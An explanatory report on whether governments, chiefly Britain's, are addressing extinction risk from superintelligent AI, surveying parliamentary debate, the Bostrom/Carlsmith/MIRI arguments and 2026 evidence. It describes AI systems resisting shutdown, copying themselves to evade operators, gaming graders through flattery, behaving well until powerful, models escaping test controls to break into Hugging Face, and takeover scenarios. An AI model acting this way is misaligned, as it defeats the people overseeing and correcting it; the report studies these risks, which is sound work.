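# Are governments doing enough about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI?

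## What is superintelligence, and how did its dangers become a matter for governments?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists, but the leading AI companies are working on systems that could do AI research by themselves. Some of the people who run or work at those companies have publicly warned that the result could kill everyone. Until 2023, that warning circulated mostly among researchers and philosophers. Since then it has come before the British Parliament repeatedly, and in November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI could get beyond human control.

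### The terms

In 1965 Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones again, and people would fall far behind. A system that outperformed the best chemists, programmers, lawyers and military planners, each at their own work, would be superintelligent, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not, because it can only play chess. Definitions in Parliament vary slightly. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than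 humans, while the House of Lords Library defines it as AI that outcompetes humans in all cognitive tasks. Rough adds that people still dispute whether ASI is possible.

Unlike superintelligence, frontier AI already exists. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT. The model behind the first ChatGPT was frontier AI in 2022 but would not qualify today.

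Extinction risk is the chance that a development ends the human species. It is narrower than catastrophic risk. An engineered virus that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. The distinction matters in official statements because a minister can fully answer questions about catastrophe or security without addressing extinction.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The House of Lords Library, following a 2025 international scientific report, distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors who have automated are pulling ahead. For example, an electricity company might let AI run its network for so long that none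 of its engineers could take over. In the active form, the system undermines control, for example by copying itself to other computers before its operators can switch it off.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a manager tells an AI to reduce customer complaints. An aligned system finds out what is wrong with the product, while a misaligned one disables the complaints form. The problem is awkward because a system can follow an instruction without doing what the person intended.

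Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's further step, in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same, with little or no human involvement. An example would be a model that designed, trained and tested its own successor over a weekend while the laboratory's staff were at home, provided the successor could do the same. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body for testing frontier AI, explains the loop in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If the loop runs fast enough, new abilities may arrive before anyone has measured the last ones or tested safeguards against them. Each generation also shapes the next more as AI does more of the work.

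### How close it is

As of December 2026, AI does a large part of the work of building AI. According to the AI Security Institute, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models made as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio is sceptical because Anthropic commissioned the METR study, withheld from publication the evidence that METR found most useful, and was days away from selling its shares to the public. Code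 output is also an imperfect proxy for research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so AI development is not yet fully automated, though it depends much less on human labour than it did a year or two ago.

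Officials treat the subject as near-term because of that trend. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on it in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), and he read their conclusion to MPs the next day. The Straits Times quoted the main passages in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and they saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham went somewhat further, calling the approach of self-building AI a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's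 Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The directors' conclusion, as he read it out, mentioned control and harm but not extinction.

### From one sentence to the prime minister

The word "extinction" entered public debate about AI in earnest on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta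 did not sign. The organisers kept the text short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. Signatories therefore did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, how it would come about or what governments should do. The statement is good evidence that eminent people in the field took the possibility seriously, but it did not give governments a plan.

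Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street that year. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The New York Times. In November 2023 he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments that attended signed a declaration acknowledging substantial risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and agreed that it was urgent to understand them better. The declaration committed governments to studying the problem but did not require companies to do anything.

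The Bletchley summit's more lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched there and which Rough describes as the first state-backed organisation of its kind in the world. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff, many of them from AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of public money, compared with roughly $10 million that year for its American counterpart. Its researchers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. Sunak said he founded it because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI can test their models, but it is not a regulator and has no power to act against a company whose model falls short.

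On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Most of it dealt with familiar matters, including the use of AI by terrorists and hostile states, but he also raised a possible future danger from AI systems that act on their own and "may evade human oversight and control". He said that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm (Holden, 2025). He offered no evidence that such a system existed, and he did not mention extinction. But because the head of MI5 had named loss of control as something his service should be thinking about, members of either House of Parliament could now ask ministers about it without first having to show that the subject was respectable.

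The question became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, said such incidents helped prompt him to speak out. He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who speak more soberly to the press express the same fear in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan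 for aligning a superintelligence.

Critics replied that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only the largest firms could bear. That may explain some corporate statements, but it explains Coxon's less well, since he was leaving and accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen, who had been interviewing people inside the companies for months, thought the fear was real but conceded that outsiders have no way to validate such vague warnings. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regards the incidents to date as mostly security failures and better security practice as the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the future, and his point about what to do with present systems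 neither confirms nor refutes Coxon's forecast.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI raised a different concern, about the company's working habits. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years there and had written the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his remark that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that suits software development but not running a nuclear reactor. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture was at fault.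 OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account is arguably stronger evidence than Coxon's, because it describes working habits that he saw for himself. Coxon was an equally good witness to what his colleagues believed, but no insider's testimony can settle whether they are right about superintelligence.

Parliament reacted within days. On 13 October a House of Commons committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left. It put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would keep an inquiry open indefinitely. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted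 that the government had not yet decided how or when it would act.

### What a government can do

The possible actions fall into seven categories. Most of the examples in the table come from proposals that the House of Lords Library collected for peers. These proposals came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation; RAND, an American research organisation that the British government commissioned; ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence; and the Center for AI Safety.

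| Means | What the government does | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Pays for work on controlling and aligning AI | AISI's alignment team funds outside researchers |
| Testing | Has experts probe models for dangerous abilities | AISI tests models; the Ada Lovelace Institute wants tests before release to be compulsory |
| Disclosure rules | Obliges developers to report risks and incidents | RAND suggests mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers |
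| Licensing | Forbids certain development or releases without a permit | Many states already do this for medicines and nuclear plants |
| Powers to stop | Orders a company to halt training or withdraw a model | The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to be able to intervene; ControlAI wants a ban |
| Liability | Makes companies answer in law for harm | The Center for AI Safety would hold cloud providers liable for escaped AI on their hardware |
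| Treaties | Agrees limits with other states | The Center for AI Safety proposes matching off switches in different countries |

These measures differ in how much legal authority they need. A government can fund research whenever it likes. It can test models only if it has access to them, which a company may grant voluntarily. Anthropic let AISI examine its Mythos model in April 2026, while withholding it from the public, but AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. To require access, or anything lower in the table, a government needs statutory power, meaning legal authority that a company cannot refuse. Treaties bind states, which must then usually pass their own laws to bind companies.

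Licensing requires a company to satisfy the government before it proceeds, while a power to stop the company leaves the government to notice the danger and act in time. Liability could not be enforced after extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, but it can make companies more careful about smaller failures.

### How ministers answer to Parliament

British ministers must account to Parliament for what their departments do, and much of the evidence about the government's view of extinction risk comes from answers to parliamentary questions. Members of the Commons or the Lords can question a minister orally in the chamber and follow up at once, so the minister cannot rely entirely on a prepared text. Departments draft and publish replies to written questions, usually within a couple of weeks, and these replies tend to be more exact and more guarded.

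Short debates give members more time to discuss a subject. One member raises it, others speak, and a minister responds at the end, normally without a vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, secured one for 8 January 2026 on what the government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", citing McCallum's warning in his question. MPs hold similar debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber of the Commons, where they discussed AI safety in December 2025.

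Select committees are small cross-party groups that question ministers, officials and outside witnesses, often for two hours or more, and publish reports to which the government is expected to reply. They can also follow up on what ministers have told them. After Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, spoke to one committee in December 2025 of the need for AI safety legislation, its chair told MPs that the committee would hold her to it. The Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the other committees, questions the prime minister, and Burnham read out AISI's conclusion there. None of these procedures can force a minister to adopt a policy or even to give a direct answer, but they produce a dated public record that includes the questions ministers chose not to answer.

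## Why might a superintelligent AI wipe out humanity, and does the argument hold?

The argument is that AI can become far more capable than humans, that developers do not know how to give such a system the goals they intend, and that almost any goal would give it reason to stay switched on, acquire resources and resist correction. Companies and states may build it anyway because each fears that a rival will. The system would then take control and use the resources people need to survive for its own goals, killing them even if it did not hate them. The earlier steps are fairly well supported, although none is certain. The step from losing control to extinction has the weakest support, and several of the best-known probability estimates are for outcomes short of extinction.

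### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good raised the possibility of human extinction before he published his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He wrote that this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how the explosion could happen. Engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with the infant Newton's for a little more. They could then teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He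 guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but that it probably did not.

The 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Some retellings leave out this condition, including Gizmodo's, which ends the quotation just before it. Good later grew less hopeful. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* describes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

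The argument depends on machines becoming far more capable than humans, but not on this happening suddenly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that feedback loops can peter out, and that gradual progress could also create serious risk. There is a strong case that machine ability will not stop at the human level. The human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, limits that do not apply to a data centre. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, adds that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating every human in three days. Go is a closed game with clear rules, so that example proves little about science or politics. More recent evidence goes beyond games. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports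 that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

### Intelligence does not choose the goal

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard argument for doubting that a very intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill can serve any end, so in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island.

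The thesis could be true even if there are objective moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and so could a machine that lacked any faculty people may have for grasping moral truths. But the thesis concerns only what is possible. It does not make bad goals likely, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

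His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue the same subgoals. Take a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It will calculate fewer if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has reason to prevent both. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it also has reason to acquire them. The same reasoning applies to sand-counting, paperclips and most other goals that extend into the future. The system doesn't need to fear death to act this way. Good had remarked in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. Even a system with a limited goal may keep acquiring resources. If Bostrom's agent has to make 32 paperclips and extra resources have no downside for it, it can go on acquiring them to check repeatedly that there really are 32.

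Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions tend to omit. An agent may not find resources worth the effort if it lacks easy ways to get them, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them. It may have reason to change its own goals, for example to become a partner that others can trust. Cooperating with people might also be its best strategy for a long time. But Bostrom warns against relying on this, because the system would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to achieve more without people. Good behaviour while a system is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

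### Why developers might not get the goal they want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell compares AI developers to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food, his drink and his daughter. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it does so with a fast chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. More generally, if a powerful optimiser's score depends on only some of the things people care about, it will push the others to extreme values whenever that raises the score even slightly. Russell's remedy is to build machines that remain unsure what people want.

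Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think developers cannot yet reliably give a machine any chosen goal, even a badly chosen one like Midas's. Developers create a modern AI through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers and keeps the changes that improve the system's measured behaviour, rather than by writing down its goals. Training therefore preserves whatever internal mechanism produces good scores, whether or not it matches what the developers intended. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares this with natural selection, which favoured squirrels that survived the winter and so gave them an urge to hoard nuts without any understanding of winter. In humans it produced a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented sweets.

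In the AI version of the problem, people might rate a chatbot's answers, and training would favour the highly rated ones. Almost the same data would fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped". These goals favour different answers when flattery or deception earns a better rating than the truth. Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, raised a similar worry to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. He said that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

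Critics think the comparison with evolution is misleading because evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can watch what they are making. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, answers the squirrel problem by saying that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions. On this view, dog breeding is a better model than natural selection, since breeders wanted friendly animals and largely got them. Others reply that developers can only penalise what they notice. Carlsmith observes that punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. AI training also differs from dog breeding because a superintelligent AI could understand the process better than the people running it.

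Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that training can fail to give an AI the goals its developers intended, and a weaker one that the failure must be large enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking would do a lot to prevent this. MIRI answers that no test can reproduce the situation that matters, in which the system really could take over. That is true, but it leaves the outcome uncertain and doesn't show that disaster will follow.

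### Competition

So far the argument shows only that a superintelligence would be dangerous to build. People could wait until they knew how to build it safely. The conclusion that it will cause human extinction also depends on the premise that someone will build it before then.

Carlsmith argues that if making a system safe costs money or reduces its abilities, a careful developer falls behind a careless one and comes under pressure to cut corners too. Developers also differ in how risky they think the work is, and the one with the lowest estimate, or the greatest appetite for profit or power, may set the pace for everyone. Rivalry between states adds the risk of theft. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that a laboratory that paused for safety reasons might lose its models or methods to an adversary, who would carry on. According to Constantin, Christiano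 told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

This premise is about what people will choose to do, and they sometimes choose otherwise. Carlsmith notes that humanity has refrained from cloning people, and that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950. He also gives climate change as an example on the other side, since decades of clear warnings have not solved it. Christiano himself thought a pause on improving AI training methods would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, though he admitted that few people share his view.

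### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities to the premises of a version of the argument. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems, which need not be superintelligent, also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He estimated how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe (a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

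| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, yet still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
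| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first premise was a forecast in 2021 and now looks close to settled. Setting its probability to 1 gives 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 8%. But the other estimates may depend on the first. Carlsmith was somewhat reassured that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling an AI's objectives. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time, so his 40% for the third premise is probably too low. Conversely, each year in which people use such systems without disaster is modest evidence against the fourth.

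Small disagreements about the premises also multiply into large differences in the result. With the first premise still at 100%, a pessimist who gives premises three, four and five probabilities of 60%, 80% and 60% gets 22%. An optimist who gives them 20%, 50% and 20% gets 1.5%. Neither set of estimates is outlandish. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

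The exercise helps locate disagreements. Someone who thinks the risk is only 0.1% has to say which premise is nearly false. Reaching that figure by lowering only the third premise would mean cutting its probability from 40% to about 0.5%, which is a very confident claim about a problem no one has solved. The exercise cannot measure the risk, since every input is a judgement. It may underestimate the risk, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any single step and because catastrophe could come by routes that skip a premise. It may also overestimate the risk, since the people Carlsmith discusses these questions with most are, he says, heavily selected for being worried about them.

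None of the six premises is that everyone dies. A future in which people live on permanently under machine control would count as a catastrophe in his calculation, but not as extinction.

### What the published estimates are about

That difference often gets lost when people repeat the estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" for "AI catastrophe", which could cover several different outcomes. The article also quotes two Anthropic employees. Samuel Marks spoke of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", while Evan Hubinger specifically meant the death of all humans. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger also said that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

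Christiano's figure is for takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but he did not say that this meant extinction. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

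| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, if governments take no aggressive action soon | None stated | Over 90% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | About 10% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | Over 10% |
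| Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Grace's survey, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | 5% (median) |

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. Hubinger and Christiano both put the risk at roughly 10%, but Christiano's estimate is for a single year, and a 10% risk every year would add up to 65% over a decade. Christiano did not claim that the risk would stay constant, and he thought it would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. His estimate assumes perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if the industry does not slow down.

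The survey is the best guide to opinion beyond the companies and the campaigners, but it is already dated because researchers answered it before AI systems were doing much AI research. The wording also affected the answers. The median rose from 5% to 10% when a question specified that humans had been unable to control the AI. Only a minority of the researchers contacted by Grace and her colleagues replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Even so, a median of 5% means that half the respondents gave at least that probability to an outcome about as bad as any people can imagine.

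### Do machines have any motive to take over?

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity are confusing intelligence with a desire for power. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social primates. They said a machine has no such history and will not develop the drive unless someone builds it in.

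Bostrom's pi-calculating system has no drive to dominate, but it still has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Russell makes the same point with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His answer is fair for short, bounded errands but weaker for the tasks that companies most want to automate, such as running a business or a research programme, which have no natural end. It also assumes that developers know how to build in the safeguards, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

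LeCun also argues that language models do not understand the physical world and will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, superintelligence will need a different design and may take longer, but the questions about its goals would remain.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the most complete alternative account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Laboratories can invent new methods quickly, but hospitals, factories and governments take years to reorganise around them, especially where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is not the same as power, because a system can do only what people let it do. People can limit its access, monitor its actions and keep the ability to shut it down, as they already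 do with other complex systems. They doubt that anyone would give a system great power before it had proved reliable with less.

The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for most of the economy but much less so for AI companies. They can use their own models without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to approve them, and they already rely on these models for a large part of their research. If the dangerous feedback loop occurs inside an AI company, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Proven reliability is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a system that planned ahead would have reason to behave well until it had the power it needed.

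Narayanan and Kapoor would expect smaller accidents to prompt corrections long before a disaster. Carlsmith also expects such "warning shots" and thinks they might be enough, but he gives reasons for doubt. Developers may notice a problem without solving it, because a quick fix can remove the visible behaviour while leaving its cause. More capable systems will also be better at judging which misbehaviour people would catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. And some developers may see the warnings and carry on. The race to build more capable AI continued after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026.

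### Physical limits on a takeover

To act in the physical world, a superintelligent AI would still need laboratories, supply chains and power stations. Carlsmith lists what a hostile system might need, including computers, money, human workers and new technology, and observes that it would not get any of these automatically. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide. The system would also face human defenders with AI tools of their own. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that AI power-seeking that had already caused a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity.

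MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. A week would give them about 190 years of thinking. MIRI concedes that this would not produce 190 years of technological progress, because experiments take time. But fast thinkers can plan each experiment as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, replace some tests with simulation, and work on very small machines or microorganisms, which reproduce quickly.

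These replies show that physical limits might not save people, but not how long a takeover would take. MIRI's suggestion that the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months depends on self-replicating machinery that no one has built. A slower takeover is easier to defend as a forecast. The system could buy services, hire people who did not know whom they were working for, and become so useful that shutting it down would be too disruptive. People would have more time to notice, but they might still not act.

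### From takeover to extinction

MIRI gives three reasons to expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. People need air, water, food and land, all of which a superintelligence could put to other uses. People are also a threat to it, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. And even if it regarded people as harmless, it might kill them as a side effect, for instance through waste heat from enormous industrial projects.

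Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners. Under comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. Horses lost their jobs after the car arrived, and owners sent many of them to slaughter. This reply defeats the economic argument, but people might survive for other reasons. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which people share power with AI systems they cannot remove, though he doubts that these would be stable. His comparison with chimpanzees also supports both sides, because chimpanzees have no say over their future but still exist. If a superintelligence could reach the resources of space, leaving the Earth habitable would mean giving up only a tiny part of what it could have.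 Even a slight regard for people might then be enough to save them, but no one knows whether a superintelligence would have any.

Christiano distinguishes an AI takeover from human extinction. He told his Toronto audience that many people would be "reasonably likely" to die during a takeover or soon after it, then discussed the case in which they survive. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had warned in September 2026 that "most people could die", which is still short of extinction. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, his 10% risk of takeover would mean a 5% risk of extinction, but nobody has good grounds for choosing a half over a tenth or nine tenths.

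### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Humanity has never built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. There is also no accepted theory from which to derive the probability, and nobody can check how well forecasters predict an event that has never happened. The spread of the estimates supports their argument. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, once put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe between 10% and 90%.

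Predictions about timing have also been poor. Cal Newport's *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay* describes a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The machine Good predicted for 1978 did not arrive. These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, including Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. They are a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a forecaster who is wrong about when a machine will arrive may still be right about what it would do.

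Carlsmith accepts most of the criticism of his numbers but publishes them anyway. He argues that phrases such as "significant risk" hide disagreement, and that critics can see what to attack when they are given a number. He adds that people who try to influence the future are betting on it whether or not they write down the odds. Low estimates are open to the same objection, because someone who calls the risk negligible also has no past superintelligences to count from and has to defend that judgement with the same kinds of argument about goals, training, competition and control.

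## What does today's AI show about the risk of losing control?

In 2026 AI agents cheated on their own tests, deceived people and broke into real companies' systems, although nobody had authorised them to. AI also took over much of the day-to-day work of building its successors that year. These events support the early steps of the argument for extinction risk, above all the claim that developers cannot reliably make AI behave as they intend. They provide much less evidence about whether an AI could take over, or would kill everyone if it did. The incidents happened during tests or inside AI companies, and none left people permanently unable to stop the system.

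### AI's share of AI research

In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell described how much of the leading companies' research AI now does. The first row of the table gives a figure from the letter, as reported in Faisal (2026), *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The second comes from a German commentary on the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). The other two are Anthropic's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* and *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

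| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Agent work that an average OpenAI researcher directs in a working day | Half an eight-hour day (early 2026) | Nearly six eight-hour days (later in 2026) |
| Share of new code at Anthropic that Claude writes | Low single figures (early 2025) | Over 80% (2026) |
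| How much faster Claude can make a piece of training code run | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |

"Leads" in the first row means that AI does the work and people supervise only at a high level. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a slightly different date for the starting figure of 1%, five months before August, but in both versions the share rose from about 1% to about 25% in half a year. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their several-hour research tasks without human help. The company valued its research agents' September usage at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding stock.

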